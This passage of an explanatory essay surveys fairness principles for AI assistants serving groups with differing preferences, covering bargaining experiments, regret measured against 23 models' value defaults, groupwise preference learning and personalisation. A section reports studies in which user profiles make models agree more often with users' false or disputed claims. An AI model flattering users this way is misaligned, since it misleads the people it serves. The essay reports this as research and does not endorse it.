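Nash's axiom is about utility, not money. If the students also cared about equality, their utilities weren't proportional to their own earnings, so the axiom might still hold for their true utilities. That defence doesn't help a developer much, because reward models measure how much people like responses, not how they feel about other people's results.

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports a larger modern experiment with 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money. The 12 situations differed in how many eggs each player's hens laid, how many hens each player would get without an agreement, and whether one player paid tax on high earnings.

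| Rule | Agreements that matched it |
|---|---|
| Equal earnings | 45.5% |
| Equal earnings, unless that puts someone below their fallback | 43.0% |
| Nash product | 27.7% |
| Equal gains over the fallbacks | 24.4% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% |

The percentages add up to more than 100% because some rules give the same division in some situations. Navarro and Veszteg didn't test minimax regret, but their results count against it. When one player's hens lay two eggs each instead of one, that player has more to lose, so minimax regret would give them more hens. In the experiment, players received about 16 fewer hens for each extra egg per hen.

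Fallbacks mattered less than bargaining theory predicts. Under Nash bargaining, one more hen in a player's fallback should add half a hen to what that player gets in the agreement, but it typically added about a tenth of a hen. Some players even accepted less than their fallback to make earnings equal. As with the grapefruit, people wanted equal levels, but only if the sacrifice was not too large. When equal earnings meant giving up 17% of the fallback, 32% of agreements were equal. That share fell to about 19% when the sacrifice was 44%, and to zero when it was 62%.

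An assistant's users may be less drawn to equality than these bargainers, because they can't see how much other groups benefit. Navarro and Veszteg note that in earlier experiments, including Roth and Malouf's, the tendency towards equal monetary payoffs seemed to depend on what the players knew about each other's payoffs.

People don't always choose equal levels, even when everyone can see the payoffs. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, found that a large proportion of pairs chose an unequal outcome with a higher total over an equal and efficient one. More pairs did so when the unequal outcome gave one player more, although this also increased the inequality. They also found that people were drawn to compromises in a way that violates the independence of unused options. Minimax regret and Kalai–Smorodinsky violate it too, but that doesn't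 show that the players were thinking about regret.

People's choices also depend on what they think they are equalising. Exley and Kessler (2020) asked participants to adjust two people's holdings of small and large tokens. In 28% to 48% of decisions, participants equalised a narrow measure, such as one kind of token, rather than the total money. People asked about a single prompt might likewise try to equalise the groups' satisfaction with the response, even if one group gets far more from the assistant overall.

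### Fair rents

Maximin also has some support from people who had a real division problem. Spliddit is a website that helps housemates assign rooms and split the rent. In *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, Gal and colleagues (2017) consider prices at which nobody would prefer another room at its price. Many sets of prices usually pass this test, and the researchers choose the one that maximises the lowest benefit any tenant gets, where benefit is what the room is worth to the tenant minus what they pay.

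Of 344 Spliddit users invited to rate two solutions to their own past rent-division problem, 46 took part. One solution used the maximin prices and the other an arbitrary set of envy-free prices. In one case, the arbitrary prices gave three tenants benefits of $21, $186 and $825, while the maximin prices gave each of them $344. Participants rated the maximin solution significantly higher, both for their own result and for its fairness to the others. On real problems from the site with two to four tenants, maximin reduced the gap between the best-off and worst-off tenants by an average of 9% of the total rent.

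The study shows only that people prefer maximin to an arbitrary choice, which is a weak test. With two tenants, it also can't distinguish level-based from regret-based fairness. Suppose the rent is $1,000, and one tenant values the larger room at $600 while the other tenant values it at $400. Any price from $400 to $600 for that room is envy-free, so each tenant could gain at most $200. At $500, both gain $100 and both fall $100 short of their best result, so $500 is the best price by either criterion. The two criteria can differ with three or more tenants, but the researchers didn't show participants a regret-based solution.

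### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, examined the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with some players in much better positions than others. The other three players were bots, though the researchers told participants this in only one study. An AI assistant could either help the worst-placed players or maximize the group's harvest by helping the best-placed ones. Some participants chose between these principles before they knew their own position, and others chose afterwards.

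In four studies, not knowing their position made people more likely to choose the principle that favoured the worst-off, multiplying the odds by between 2.2 and 9.3. At a factor of 2.2, if half the people who knew their position chose that principle, 69% of those who didn't would choose it. The remaining study replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect, so part of the result may depend on wording.

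The researchers then gave participants new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, they looked at people who now had a selfish reason to switch. Among those who had favoured the worst-off, 66% kept their choice if they had made it without knowing their position, compared with 30% if they had known it. Only 29% of those who had chosen the highest total without knowing their position kept that choice.

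The reasons participants gave support the view that the dispute is about moral ideals rather than risk. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices made behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%.

Neither principle mentioned regret. The assistant could collect more trees in the better positions, so withholding its help there probably caused the largest regret. Under minimax regret, the best policy was therefore probably also the one with the highest total. A vote for the worst-off principle counts against both minimax regret and maximizing the total, but a vote for the other principle doesn't show which of these the voter had in mind.

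Asking people to choose between two principles can also hide support for a compromise. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and others, in which people favoured raising the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. That minimum resembles the floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues proposed, and a preference for it would explain why so many people abandoned maximin when it required a large sacrifice.

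### An experiment that would separate regret from level

*AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026) offers a more precise way to measure how much weight someone gives the worst-off. It assumes that a person judges an outcome by a power mean of the groups' losses, where p = 1 gives the average and higher values of p give the largest loss more weight.

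Each answer narrows the range of p. Suppose one outcome gives two equally large groups losses of 10 and 0, and another gives each a loss of 7. A person with p = 1 prefers the first, because its average loss is lower. Someone who prefers the second must have a p above about 1.94. The next question tests a value within the remaining range. On average, the method needed no more than ten questions.

Becquey and colleagues have so far tested it on only four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. The answers depended on where the search began. In a disaster relief scenario, all four models ended close to p = 1 when the search started there, but leaned towards favouring the worst-off when it started at the other extreme. The starting point might influence people just as easily, so a study with human participants would need to vary it.

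The method measures losses from a common zero, but it would work equally well with regrets. To find out which of the two people care about, a researcher could keep the groups' levels the same and change only what each group could have had. Suppose participants choose between three policies for an assistant:

| Policy | Levels (A, B) | Regrets if both optima are 60 | Regrets if the optima are 80 and 40 |
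|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 50, 10 |
| 2 | 40, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 |
| 3 | 50, 10 | 10, 50 | 30, 30 |

All three policies give the groups a total of 60, so a preference for the highest total can't affect the answers. If both groups' optima are 60, policy 1 gives them equal levels, equal regrets and equal fractions of their optima. If the optima are 80 and 40, policy 1 still gives equal levels, but policy 2 gives each group half its optimum and policy 3 gives equal regrets. People who care only about levels would choose policy 1 in both cases. A shift towards policy 3 in the second case would be evidence that people care about regret, and a shift towards policy 2 would be evidence for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

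The participants should be outsiders with nothing to gain, and the policies should have neutral labels. Half should be told that the numbers describe a need, such as correct medical information, and half that they describe a taste, such as a preferred tone. Another version could explain why A's optimum is higher, since the reason may affect how seriously people take A's complaint.

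## One model or several: regret measured in today's assistants

A group's regret under a shared policy, unlike its utility level, also measures how much the group would gain from having its own model. Under the minimax regret policy in the running example, A and B each fall 0.9 short of their optimum, so giving each its own model would raise average utility from 4.1 to 5. Under the maximin policy, separate models would raise it from 0.9 to 5, and almost all of the gain would go to A.

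A's regret depends on what the developer could have offered. If the developer could realistically have built a specialised model that serves A better than any shared one, A's regret is higher, just as it is when the developer leaves a better response unused.

### Comparing people's priorities with models' defaults

Mitic and colleagues measured this kind of regret for real assistants. Participants faced ten dilemmas, each a choice between two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity), with one dilemma for every pair. They answered each dilemma twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, and the researchers counted only the choices that stayed the same. A person's weight for a value is the share of these consistent choices in which they picked that value.

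They tested language models' default behaviour on the same dilemmas in 21 wordings and kept the 23 models that answered consistently enough. These came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Grok and DeepSeek families. The newest included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer their developers' latest models.

If πᵢₖ is the weight that person i gives value k, and αₖ is the weight a model gives it, the person's utility from the model is

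Uᵢ(α) = Σ πᵢₖ · αₖ

The regret for a menu of models is

(largest πᵢₖ) − (highest Uᵢ(α) of any model on the menu)

The first term is the utility of an ideal model that puts all its weight on the person's top value. The second assumes that everyone finds the available model that suits them best, which favors the existing assistants.

For someone who weights autonomy at 0.4, helpfulness and honesty at 0.2 each, and safety and equity at 0.1 each, Grok 4 is the best of the 23 models, with a utility of about 0.21. The ideal model would give this person a utility of 0.4, so the regret is about 0.19.

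| Top value | Share of participants | Average lead over second value | Average regret with 23 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 0.079 | 0.106 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0.154 | 0.201 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0.078 | 0.126 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 0.203 | 0.175 |
| **Everyone** | | | **0.140** |

None of the 23 models puts autonomy or helpfulness first, although about 37% of participants do. Participants who put autonomy first have the highest regret. Few put equity first, but those who do have the strongest preferences, measured by the gap between their top value and the next.

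The models' answers were also more one-sided than people's. In the dilemma about the resignation letter, 64% of participants wanted the assistant to go through the user's options first, and the models chose this in 98% of trials. In another dilemma, 74% of participants wanted the assistant to write a satirical sketch as the user had conceived it, but the models did so in only 30% of trials. In five of the six model families, the newest version gave autonomy less weight than the oldest did, mostly in these two low-stakes dilemmas.

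### Would two models be better than 23?

Mitic and colleagues then calculated regret for menus of imaginary models, each devoted to one value.

| Menu | Average regret | Largest group regret |
|---|---|---|
| 23 real models | 0.140 | 0.201 |
| Honesty | 0.139 | 0.272 |
| Honesty, autonomy | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Autonomy, equity | 0.102 | 0.152 |
| Safety, honesty, autonomy | 0.032 | 0.215 |
| Honesty, autonomy, equity | 0.045 | 0.093 |
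| All except helpfulness | 0.014 | 0.078 |

Two hypothetical models produce 47% less average regret than the 23 real ones. But that pair leaves people who put equity first with a regret of 0.247, more than any group has with the real models. A developer who wanted to limit the largest regret would offer an autonomy model and an equity model instead.

Part of the difference between 0.140 and 0.074 comes from the scoring, which gives the imaginary models an advantage that no real model could match. Each value appears in only four of the ten dilemmas, so a model that answers all of them consistently can't give any value a weight above 0.4. GPT-5 gives safety 0.394, close to the maximum, while each imaginary model gives a single value a weight of 1. Even a model that agreed with the person in the example above on all ten dilemmas would leave that person with a regret of 0.14, because its utility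 would be only 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.26.

The scoring also affects the finding about equity. Someone who answers all ten dilemmas consistently can have a lead of at most 0.2, so an average of 0.203 must include people with inconsistent answers, which the researchers dropped. Because each person's weights add up to 1, the study can't show whether one person has more at stake overall than another.

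In an appendix, Mitic and colleagues instead measure regret as the distance between a person's weights and those of the closest model. On this measure, the honesty and autonomy pair does 3.6 times worse than the 23 real models. Three models with more balanced weights, chosen to fit clusters of participants, do slightly better than the 23. The most useful one model to add gives autonomy a weight of 0.31, about twice as much as any real model does. The evidence that current defaults neglect autonomy is therefore stronger than the evidence for replacing them with a few extreme models.

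All the participants lived in the United States, and a single dilemma represented each pair of values. The participants' choices often didn't follow a fixed ranking. Among sets of three choices comparing three values, 19% went in a circle, such as safety over honesty, honesty over autonomy and autonomy over safety. Random choices would do this 25% of the time. With different dilemmas, many people might have had a different top value.

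### Individual fit, equal regret and a small menu

Mitic and colleagues also prove what they call a trilemma. A developer may be unable to give everyone the model that suits them best, keep regret equal across groups and offer only a few models at the same time. Suppose that under every menu within the developer's limit, the average regrets of the best-served and worst-served groups differ by more than δ + ε, even when everyone gets their best available model. If the developer gives people models up to ε worse than their best, each group's average regret rises by at most ε, so the difference stays above δ.

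The proof is simple because it assumes the large difference. Whether real menus have one is an empirical question. With three single-value models, the largest group regret is at least 0.093, while groups whose top value is on the menu have no regret. Balanced models might do better, but the smallest possible difference for them was not calculated.

Equal regret isn't an attractive goal in itself, though. With honesty, autonomy and equity on the menu, the developer could equalise regrets only by giving worse models to all three groups that put one of those values first, which would help nobody. Minimax regret doesn't require this. The more useful choice is between the two menus of three in the table, one with the lower average regret and the other with a much lower maximum.

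### Learning a policy for overlapping groups

One model can treat groups differently by using what it knows about each user, so a developer doesn't need separate models. Brodkey and colleagues proposed groupwise learning from human feedback in October 2026. In this method, the developer lists the groups in advance and learns a policy from one comparison per user, aiming for every group to do about as well as it would under its own best fixed mixture.

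With separate groups, the developer could simply train a policy for each. But a 50-year-old woman belongs both to the group of women and to the group of people over 45, and she can get only one mixture. Training a policy for every combination of memberships would solve this, but five groups can produce 32 combinations, and each would have little data. The new method instead keeps one mixture per group and repeats three steps:

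- It gives the user a weighted average of the mixtures of all the groups they belong to.
- It records which of two responses the user prefers.
- It updates the mixtures of all those groups, and gives more weight to groups whose own mixture seems better than the average the user got.

The final policy averages the policies from all the rounds. With enough data, Gölz and colleagues' bound on distortion for the whole population also holds for every listed group. The guarantee is stronger for a group whose members agree. If they all share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the model to give it every time, the group gets nearly its best possible result. Smaller groups need more data for the same accuracy. A group with 1% of users requires ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10%.

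The benchmark is low for a group whose members disagree, since even the group's best fixed mixture disappoints many of them. A policy that treats members differently can beat it. In the running example, the best shared policy averages 4.5, while giving each group its favourite averages 5. The distortion for the whole population is then 4.5/5 = 0.9, where 1 means matching the best fixed mixture.

Good results for every group don't guarantee a good result overall, because people who belong to two groups count twice. Suppose three equally large sets of users all want the same response, but only the second set gets it. If one group contains the first and second sets and another contains the second and third, each group gets half of what it could have had, while the whole population gets a third. Including the whole population as one of the groups avoids this.

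In the coffee experiment, the groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. The researchers calculated the distortion of the worst-served group in each run and averaged the results.

| Method | Average worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 |
| Even mixture, no training | 1.12 |
| Same algorithm, one group containing everyone | 1.25 |
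| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the group gets about 78% of its benchmark, and 1.08 means about 93%. That is a large improvement over Nash learning, but the untrained mixture already gives about 89%. The researchers chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the population's, which probably made the benefit of treating groups separately look larger than usual. Neither of the other trained methods used group information, so the experiment doesn't show that this is the best way to use that information.

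A second test used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Groupwise learning had a worst-group distortion of 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for the even mixture. But a language model produced the ratings by playing 16 different characters, so the test is weak evidence about real people.

### The case for personalisation

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that when groups want different things, giving each user what they want improves service for people with minority preferences without making it worse for anyone else. In response to the objection that separate models cost too much, Gârbacea points to a system that runs thousands of small model adjustments on a single processor. That reduces the cost of running the variants, but the developer still has to test them, and Mitic and colleagues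 suggest that such costs are one reason companies offer so little variety.

Competition might supply some variety. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) proves that under certain market conditions, providers that tailor their models to each user serve every user as well as a fully aligned model would, even if no provider shares any user's goals. The conditions are stricter if providers can't tell users apart. The 23 defaults are similar, which suggests that competition hasn't yet produced much variety in what people get without changing settings.

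There is less evidence that personalisation makes people happier with an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for others it had a profile based on a survey. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it had no significant effect on how useful, competent or appropriate they found the chatbot. One possible reason is that any chatbot can adapt to what a user says during a conversation. The method of personalisation may also matter, since Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Kirk and others in which users preferred models fine-tuned on preference data to models given information about the user only in the prompt.

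### When the developer guesses wrong

Personalisation can increase the largest regret if the developer is unsure who the user is. Suppose the developer can guess whether a user belongs to A or B, and is right 80% of the time for both groups. If the model always gives the guessed group's favourite, A's regret is 1.8 and B's is 0.2. The largest regret is then twice the 0.9 that a single shared policy would achieve.

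With a more cautious policy, which always gives a when the guess is A but gives b only 38% of the time when the guess is B, both regrets fall to about 0.69. The guess is useful, but the developer still has to balance the groups. The model could also ask the user, as Gârbacea recommends when preferences are uncertain. That would be easy for the resignation letter.

Better guesses require more personal information. Gârbacea warns that a system can infer health conditions, finances or political views from apparently harmless preferences. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the amount of personal information people shared rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A student might have to reveal their family's income before a personalised admissions assistant mentioned the Pell Grant. A shared default that mentions the grant to everyone also helps students who would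 rather not disclose that income.

### Wants that a model shouldn't satisfy

Some users want a model to agree with them when they are wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, such as false or disputed claims. Putting a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, though not in every model.

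In three sets of human preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people favoured more agreeable responses only slightly on average. When users made unfounded moral claims or claims about other people, the results varied between datasets. In one, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 23 percentage points. In another, it was slightly more often the less agreeable one.

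A developer who counts flattery towards a user's optimum will record regret whenever the model corrects that user. It is better to exclude flattering responses from the benchmark, as with harassment. Gârbacea would personalise style, tone and level of detail, but keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed letting users adapt a model within limits set by governments and organisations.

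People also disagree about where these limits should be. In one dilemma, a user who has lost access to a psychiatrist asks how to taper off an antidepressant. Of the participants who answered consistently, 57% wanted the assistant to explain the risks and suggest affordable care, and the rest wanted it to give the standard tapering schedule with warnings. The developer must decide whether to leave this choice to users or make it a safety rule.

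### Conflicts that remain when users are known

Personalisation can't resolve a disagreement about a decision that affects other people. Another dilemma concerns a lender whose system rejects far more applicants from poorer neighbourhoods. Some participants would keep the thresholds based on risk, and others would equalise approval rates. The lender needs one policy for all its applicants, so a choice of assistants wouldn't settle the matter. Mitic and colleagues calculate regret for this dilemma in the same way as for the one about the resignation letter, so their result overstates how much a larger menu of assistants could achieve.

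Individual requests can also have effects visible only at scale. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank responses to sensitive prompts. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested. It left out others, partly because permissive rules might enable mass manipulation, a risk that people judging one prompt at a time had no reason to consider. OpenAI expects no single set of behaviours to suit everyone and raises the possibility of offering several defaults. This would help with differences in taste, but a user who chose a permissive default could still harm people who hadn't chosen it.

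The conflict is most direct when several people share one assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) notes that developers still design most assistants around a single user, even as their use increasingly involves other people. Suppose colleagues A and B share an assistant that must send a client one reply on behalf of both. A wants reply a and B wants reply b. Even with information about who they are and what each wants, the assistant can't send both.

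*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that such an assistant needs an explicit rule for resolving conflicts, because training on one user's goals doesn't provide one. Without a rule, the model may favour whoever writes most assertively. Privacy makes the problem harder. If A's reason for preferring *a* is confidential, the assistant may be able to consider it but not explain it to B, who then can't check whether A has nine times as much at stake.
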